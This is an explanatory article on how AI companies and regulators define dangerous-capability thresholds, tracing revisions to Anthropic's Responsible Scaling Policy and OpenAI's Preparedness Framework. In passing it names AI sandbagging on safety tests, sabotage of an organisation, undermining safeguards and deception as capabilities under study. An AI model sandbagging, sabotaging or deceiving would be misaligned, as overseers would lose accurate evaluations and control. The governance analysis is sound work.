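# Who Defines a Dangerous AI Capability, and Which Systems the Definition Brings Under Governance

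## What a dangerous-capability threshold is and the decisions behind it

In AI governance, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unaided. Since 2023, AI companies, and later lawmakers, have written rules that take effect once a model's ability reaches a described level, called a capability threshold. Companies usually publish their thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which capabilities the company tests for, what level it considers too dangerous, and what it will do when a model reaches that level.

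Suppose a new model completes nearly all of the 32 steps in an attack on a practice copy of a corporate network. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of test the best public proxy for the autonomous hacking that company policies describe, though they caution that it does not directly estimate success against real targets. Someone still has to decide whether the result makes the model dangerous, and companies use different criteria. OpenAI rates a model "High" if, among other things, it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". As Anterola and colleagues point out, the same ability can count as High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. A regulator therefore cannot tell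 from the test score alone whether any safeguard is due.

### From a harm to a rule

Turning a harm that everyone wants to avoid into a rule that engineers can apply takes several steps, which are unusually easy to see in Meta's framework. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lays them out side by side. Meta begins with an outcome: a break-in, automated from start to finish, at a company whose network follows best security practice. It then writes a scenario in which an attacker uses the model to ransom the company or steal its critical intellectual property, either quickly or for much less than the job would cost on the black market. From this scenario, Meta derives the ability the model would need, which is to solve complex "capture the flag" challenges as reliably as a professional. In these exercises, the player breaks into a practice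 system to find a hidden piece of text.

Meta can test for that ability. An evaluation is one or more tests meant to show whether a model has a given capability. Someone then compares the result with the written description and decides whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, safeguards follow. These lower the risk by training the model to refuse, monitoring its users, limiting access, or protecting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Meta has promised to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and no safeguard brings the risk down, according to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. People in the field call this arrangement an if-then commitment.

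Meta's staff made three inferences to connect the test to the harm, and each one makes the test a less exact measure of that harm. A fully patched company network differs from a set of puzzles, even very hard ones, and a person who is good at the puzzles can't necessarily ransom a company. Meta's choice may still be sensible, since a model that fails the puzzles seems unlikely to manage the break-in.

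Whether a model has crossed a threshold is also less clear-cut than an if-then rule suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. Faced with that uncertainty, one company might add safeguards while another might wait for proof. Unless the policy specifies who carries the burden of proof, both could say they had followed it.

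### Six decisions

Any dangerous-capability threshold depends on six decisions. One company may make all of them, or a legislature may make one or two and leave the rest to companies.

1. Which developers and models to cover. Laws often settle this with a coverage threshold, such as a company's revenue or the training compute of a model, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. Voluntary schemes tend to speak of "frontier" models, a word with competing definitions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, counts a general-purpose model only if it outperforms every model already in wide use for twelve months, so that in a slow year very few new models would qualify. And a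 model trained on specialised data, in biology for instance, could be dangerous in its own field while scoring too poorly on general tests to count as frontier at all.

2. Which harms to count. Eleven of the twelve company policies that METR compared in March 2025 mentioned biological weapons or the wider class that includes them. Two mentioned persuasion. Cohere, whose framework concentrates on risks to its business customers, listed malware and illegal discrimination but no biological weapons. A model with an extraordinary talent for manipulating voters would have crossed no threshold at most of these companies, because they had not written one for it.

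3. How to word the threshold. Magic, a developer of coding models, put a number in its policy: the model cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about) by at least a factor of ten. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, wrote of automating attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage". Many policies rest on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Uplift needs a baseline, and Amazon's is whatever research and tools are already public. That baseline rises as public tools improve, so a later model could be more capable and still provide less uplift. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects complaints that such wording is too loose to trigger anything reliably: reasonable observers can differ on what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon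 means. Microsoft's defence of qualitative wording is that it leaves room for judgement while the science is young, which is fair as far as it goes, though the judgement in question is Microsoft's.

4. Which test stands in for the wording. The UK Government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) set a demanding standard here. Developers were to tie each threshold to specific observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. The same document conceded that no predefined set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably, and recommended lower "buffer" thresholds so that a developer would act before reaching the real one. Anterola and colleagues found in 2026 that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which leaves outside observers with nothing to agree or disagree about.

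5. Who rules that a model has crossed the threshold. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, held that nothing can replace a developer's own testing, because its staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. They also wanted independent auditors, and imagined a mature system in which a risky training run might need an auditor's or regulator's approval. How to decide that a model has crossed a threshold was still an open question for the industry itself in the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

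6. Who may rewrite the rule. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. There is a good reason for this: nobody yet measures these capabilities well, and a frozen definition would soon test for the wrong thing. The difficulty is that a developer whose next model is approaching the threshold may also be the one holding the pen. Outsiders then have to tell an improvement from a convenience, mostly on the strength of the developer's own explanation.

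### Compute, capability, outcome and risk

Wording a threshold includes deciding what to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) arranges the options by their distance from harm. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is in turn a proxy for the risk it creates.

A compute threshold is therefore the crudest kind and the easiest to apply. Developers can count the operations and forecast the total before training begins. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. But better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed number can miss a small dangerous model. It can also, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, give evaluators too many large, harmless models to examine. Both the Forum and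 Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do. A model crosses Amazon's cyber threshold, for instance, if it provides material uplift that lets someone with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of hacking discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Nine of METR's twelve policies use thresholds of this kind, understandably, since a developer can test a model and compare the result with the threshold. But the test doesn't measure how many people want to attack, whether they can get access, or how well their targets defend themselves, all of which affect the risk.

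Meta uses outcome thresholds, which start from an event to be avoided and depend on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to it. The Frontier Model Forum considers this approach attractive because it is durable. Almost any useful ability also has harmful uses, but a company being held to ransom remains a bad outcome however the technology changes. However, the word "uniquely" lets a developer argue that its model enables nothing new if a competitor has already released one that can do the same thing, and several companies could each make this argument by pointing to the others. Meta also still has to test capabilities, for example with capture-the-flag challenges.

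A risk threshold directly limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. Aviation has had such limits for decades. US regulators hold that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a similar limit, under which the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. When they wrote, no AI company appeared to have a clear risk threshold.

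### Why risk should inform the threshold

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits expected deaths or damage, which is what the public cares about, while a capability threshold may cover a harmless ability or miss a harmful one. Risk thresholds also give different dangers a common unit. Without one, a company can unknowingly set its cyber and biological thresholds at different levels of risk. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder to argue, once a valuable model is ready, that whatever risk it carries is acceptable.

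The estimates are poor because accident data is scarce, understanding of how these systems fail is weak, and the worst events are rare. Assessors may also be tempted to reason backwards from the conclusion they want, adjusting the estimate instead of the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest assigning each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that one judges how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. This would make the total estimate harder to manipulate.

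They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A company or regulator first sets an acceptable level of risk. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the ways harm could occur. For example, a terrorist group might conceive of a weapon, develop it, deploy it, and kill people. Next, the analysts look for the level of biological capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, although under their proposal the risk estimate should inform the choice and not dictate it. The procedure also considers how likely harm is. In 2024, developers mostly asked only whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, which can produce thresholds that are too strict or too lax.

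Anterola and colleagues tried a version of this for cyberattacks two years later. For each type of attack they write expected yearly harm as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the damage from a success. The model's contribution is this figure with AI minus the figure without it, added up over the types of attack. A multiplier then adjusts for release conditions: it is 1 for a model that anyone can query through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher when the developer publishes the weights.

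The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate. The researchers start from an estimate of about $500 billion for the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The researchers acknowledge that the success rates and release multipliers are their own illustrative guesses, and they judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. Relying on capability thresholds for now therefore still seems sound, even for a reader who would prefer to govern by risk.

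Better data alone would not settle where to set a threshold. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. This range reflects disagreement about values, and to some extent about benefits and costs, rather than about measurement. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that experts at the 2025 summit in Paris made a similar point, that a precise probability can conceal the value judgement behind it. Some of them doubted that aviation and nuclear power were useful models for such a new and general technology. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

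If the acceptable level of risk is a value judgement, it matters who makes it. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, and the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. But they also describe a split in knowledge. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable, so neither could set a good threshold alone.

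### How companies came to set their own thresholds

In a May 2023 paper, Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes proposed testing general-purpose models for "extreme" risks, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political upheaval. Their table lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it), and self-proliferation. METR's table of what company policies covered in 2025 is narrower and omits political strategy, for example.

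Shevlane and colleagues also distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and offered a rule of thumb. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself pursues the wrong goals. This assumption is cautious and makes testing much simpler, but it sets aside likelihood, which Koessler and colleagues found missing from company thresholds a year later.

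Anthropic published the first company policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. In between, the UK government issued *Emerging Processes* ahead of its AI Safety Summit. The document used exacting language about testable observations, but the government offered it as a set of options, not as policy, and thought developers "best placed" to judge which parts applied to them. But it urged them to consult outsiders, including governments, when setting thresholds.

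At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to follow the same division of labour by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and check whether its models have breached them. Home governments provide input "as appropriate". If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company will not develop or deploy the model. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, or other factors, so long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

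The promise was voluntary. In the UK Government's announcement of the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected it to speed up shared standards. The promise did produce policies, and METR counted twelve published by March 2025, up from three in late 2024. Shared standards have been slower to come. Governments at Seoul had declared their intention to identify thresholds for severe risk, but in January 2026 Jackson and colleagues still found no single set that everyone accepted, and most existing cyber thresholds were ones companies had written for themselves.

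## Anthropic: thresholds written, revised and dropped

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its frontier safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It published version 1.0 in September 2023 and had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. The original design matched levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to define them once it better understood what such models could do. If a model was about to reach a level whose protections were not ready, the company would pause.

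Version 1.0 left fairly little to judgement. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company specified its tests in advance, and the board had to approve them. Staff tested every three months and aimed to keep a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and the threshold. A model capable of autonomous replication, meaning it could keep copies of itself running without human help, would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically.

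In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with an "affirmative case", a written argument that a model is still far enough from each threshold. It said that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that a fixed test could miss a new risk or raise a false alarm. It also changed autonomous replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that calls for more testing, because it had decided that the ability, at the level first described, did not warrant ASL-3.

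Anthropic's review of the first year helps to explain the loosening. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from some evaluations, and not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged these lapses minor and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. That may well be right, but a company can notice its own violations more easily when the rule is precise.

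### Biological weapons

Anthropic has two biological thresholds, one for attackers with little training and one for expert teams. It added the second in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in March 2025. The table compares *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and the current text.

| Version | Attackers with basic technical training | Expert teams |
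|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The model can "significantly help" them make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The model can "substantially uplift" the weapons work of moderately resourced state programmes |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The same help, but only with chemical or biological weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | The model can "significantly help" them with weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of COVID-19 |
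| 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | No change | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts in developing a new weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Version 3.0's threshold for attackers with little training left out radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as chemical and biological weapons without catastrophic potential. Help with a small poison-gas attack therefore no longer crosses the threshold.

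Anthropic changed its threshold for expert teams twice in three months. Version 3.0 required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so a model that helped such a team cause a pandemic on that scale did not qualify. Version 3.3 lowered the required damage but raised the required help. The model must now enable a well-resourced team to do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, without the leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have had to recruit. A model that greatly speeds up the team's work but leaves it needing the specialist could therefore have met the threshold in March but not in June. Anthropic's stated purpose was to track the threat better, and scarce expertise does seem a more sensible test than "significant" help.

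Unlike Amazon, Anthropic used a fixed baseline for uplift in version 2.2. It compared what an attacker could do with the model to what one could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming the attacker had funding and up to a year to work. But Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of the abilities that would make it act, which it planned to share with government institutes and other developers but not with the public.

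### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it had not ruled out that the model crossed the biological threshold. The company's own rules did not require it to establish that the model had crossed the threshold before the safeguards applied.

To keep a model at ASL-2, staff had to show that they had identified the most likely and most damaging ways to misuse it, and their tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to try to elicit those skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, using a version without the safety training that might hide them, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If they could not make this case, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".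 Anthropic noted in a footnote that a model might be treated this way for a substantial period without being demonstrably close to the threshold.

The evidence on biology was similarly inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement of version 3.0 that its models now passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests shows only knowledge, and making a weapon also takes laboratory work. The company supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

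A "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also means that a model crosses the threshold when staff are no longer confident that it lacks the ability described in the policy, whether or not it has the ability. A developer with crude tests could reach that point early, while one that accepts weak evidence of safety could delay it for years. Once a developer can't rule out an ability in one model, it will struggle to rule it out in a stronger successor, so the threshold soon stops distinguishing between new models and debate shifts to the next threshold.

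The rule worked in May 2025 partly because Anthropic, by its own account, could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. The safeguards still had flaws. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that screen for dangerous biological and chemical content. A precautionary rule is easiest to follow when the precautions demand little. If the next level would require a pause, staff have a strong reason to conclude that they can rule out the need for that level.

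### Automated AI research

Anthropic worries that models doing AI research could speed up the arrival of every other danger on its list, leaving too little time to test for them. It has found the threshold for AI research the hardest to define.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | What the change let in or left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model that can "significantly advance AI development" | Let in research ability, which version 1.0 did not cover |
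| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | AI R&D-4: a model that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. AI R&D-5: a model that can cause "dramatic acceleration" | Separated the automation of one junior job from a general speed-up |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Left out the automation of the junior job |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same doubling, which Anthropic clarified as a doubling of progress in overall capabilities | Left out a doubling of researchers' productivity that produces less than double the progress |
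| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that AI plausibly helped to cause and that seems likely to accelerate further | Left out steady progress that would have slowed without AI |

In version 2.2 Anthropic put a number on "dramatic acceleration". It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the compute used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms were worth a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training a factor of 3:

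4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of such progress in one year would multiply effective compute by 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The number is less exact than it looks, because one of its three factors was an informal estimate.

Removing AI R&D-4 mattered more than any change to the arithmetic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the one that crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in version 3.0. Being able to do a junior researcher's entire job no longer puts a model over any threshold. Anthropic did add a separate threshold for models with enough access and autonomy inside an organisation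 to sabotage it, which covers some of the same danger.

The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met when AI systems doing research only keep progress steady that would otherwise slow because the easy discoveries are gone. AI would be contributing enormously in that case, but Anthropic excluded it because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. Progress must also be double the fastest extended rate the company has seen without much help from AI, so a rapid period in the past raises the required rate.

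By then the company was close enough to the threshold for such details to decide whether it had crossed it. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a passage calling it "plausible" that Anthropic had exceeded two overall. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a wider METR study that autumn put the pace of progress at about double its earlier rate,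 with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, which is too uncertain to show with confidence which side of two a company is on.

Anthropic then determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the documents for the company's share sale. In early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

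Counting expectations makes sense for a danger that may show up in the data only after it has arrived, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously recognized an acceleration only after the fact. But expectations are harder for anyone else to check. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expected from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is a real concern given the threshold's purpose.

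### Who writes the definition and who applies it

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, hold most of the power. Together they propose changes to the policy and make the final decision on whether the company has assessed a risk adequately and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer also decides what the policy means where its wording is unclear.

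The board of directors approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that receives the company's risk reports. Under version 2.2, the board and the Trust learned of a decision to release a model before it took effect, but the policy gave them no vote on it. Version 3.0 requires both to approve the risk report, but only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers pose similar risks anyway.

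Outside reviewers can criticise Anthropic's risk reports but have no veto. Anthropic must choose reviewers without a financial interest in the company and show them a nearly complete risk report. It then asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand such a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Early experience suggests that criticism has some effect. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the first report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. In a post introducing the review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public version as the two had discussed.

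Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one it concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. The November ruling concerned future models and the general rate of progress, and Anthropic had just found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold. On a literal reading, the company could have met its most serious threshold without yet having a "highly capable" model, in which case no review would be compulsory. Anthropic has been inviting reviews anyway, so this may never matter.

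### Cyber, and a model too dangerous to release

Anthropic never wrote a threshold for hacking. In version 2.2 it listed "Cyber Operations" as an ability that needed investigation, which it described as significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic did not say what level would be too dangerous or which safeguards would follow. It promised to consult experts, run tests, and consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced cyber skills.

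Version 3.0 dropped the entry. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) noticed that Anthropic gave no explanation, and in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* they suggest that the company may have come to think cyberattacks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. None of the four later revisions restored the entry, and version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

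In April 2026, about six weeks after dropping cyber from its policy, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model to be a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them secure their own software. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much the model had improved in practice at finding them.

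This was tiered access, which Anthropic had said it would consider in the passage it later deleted. A general release would not have crossed any cyber threshold, so the company was not obliged to restrict access. The episode therefore counts in favour of company judgement, because staff saw a danger that the policy did not list and acted on it at some commercial cost, without waiting for a definition.

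The policy and the decision can also be read as consistent, because a model might be too good at hacking to sell freely without threatening civilisation. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it describes the policy as one part of its approach to safety. It handles other cyber risks elsewhere. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, for example, announced restrictions on using Claude to find new ways to break common encryption.

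But this makes the published thresholds a poor guide to which models Anthropic considers dangerous. An outsider who read version 3.0 in March 2026 could not have predicted the April decision. The policy also did not specify what level of hacking ability had led to the restriction or what would end it. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. That decision may also have been sound, but without a written threshold, customers, regulators and competitors had to trust Anthropic's judgment, and less careful managers could decide differently next time without breaking a promise.

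### The case for version 3 and the case against it

Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because of its experience with biology. It had hoped that models would cross thresholds clearly enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and its own uncertainty made it harder to persuade others. The higher safety levels also called for protections that one company could not provide alone. RAND, a research organisation, considers its highest standard for securing model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

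Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the world could become less safe because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers be able to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard alone. It still promises to delay development in limited circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and cannot yet make that argument.

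Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first. They mainly worried that dropping the general commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning because it would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk while defending the release would not get the same attention. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies.

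They came to a more favourable view partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. Since version 2.0, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally and explain its reasons for proceeding. Their remaining complaint was that the company still assesses itself. They suggested requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability level, which would have added little burden.

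Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objects that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and he identifies flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. Anthropic concedes part of this, acknowledging that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good risk assessment. It says the best solution would be for third parties to judge the arguments, but until such reviewers exist, Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument.

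In Anthropic's defence, the old thresholds were never as precise as they seemed. The public could not see the list of biological abilities that would have made the company act, and the tests could not settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic was already relying on judgement for much of the decision, and the risk reports at least expose that judgement to criticism. Mowshowitz came to agree after reading the August report, admitting in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrong to doubt the exercise, since Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

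The stronger criticism is that crossing a threshold now requires less of Anthropic. Version 3.4 describes automated AI research in more detail than any earlier version, but attaches fewer requirements to it. Under version 2.2, a doubling of the pace of progress would have required at least enough security to stop state-backed thieves from stealing the model weights. When Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the successor to that threshold, that level of security was only a recommendation to the industry. The company's own plan called for ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, alignment tests and published reports, and it was still "evaluating the implications".

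## OpenAI: what counts as a "Critical" cyber capability

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has had written thresholds for its models' hacking ability since December 2023, when it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. In September 2026 it announced that a model called Astra had reached the highest threshold, "Critical", at which it had promised to halt development. Critics had argued in July that an earlier OpenAI model had already reached that level. Whether the earlier model qualified and when OpenAI had to halt development both depended on the exact wording of the definition.

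### From four levels to two

In the 2023 version of its safety framework, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main rule was that OpenAI would not release a model rated above Medium, according to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

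The rule was looser than it sounds, because OpenAI planned to repeat its tests after adding safeguards. A model that knew how to make a weapon but refused to explain it could be rated Medium. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this "totally inadequate", since users can often get around a refusal by rewording the request.

OpenAI agreed that the approach was flawed and replaced it in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. It now rates what a model can do without safeguards, then judges separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Only the High and Critical levels remain. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards are sufficient, but a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards even during development, whether or not anyone plans to release it. It is unclear how much risk may remain. Stein-Perlman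 objects that "sufficiently minimize" would fairly describe the goal for any dangerous ability, so it commits OpenAI to very little.

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that these levels might have been non-functional, but says they were useful for comparing models on a scale that ended at Critical, where a developer should stop training. Without a Medium rating, the public has less warning that a model is approaching High.

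In the 2023 version, OpenAI also promised that independent auditors would check its test results. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI ignored that promise. Version 2 provides for outside evaluation only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, which he considers weaker but more honest.

### Five criteria, and the end of the persuasion category

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for what it calls Tracked Categories. Since April 2025 these have been biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To join the list, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

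1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario ends in harm on that scale.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
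5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

The second criterion can exclude even a large danger because it is hard to study. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It moved them to its Research Categories, a list of abilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The other categories are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", which means performing worse on a safety test than in real use. OpenAI promises to study these abilities but has set no High or Critical level for them.

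OpenAI removed persuasion from both lists. Version 1 rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. In version 2, OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

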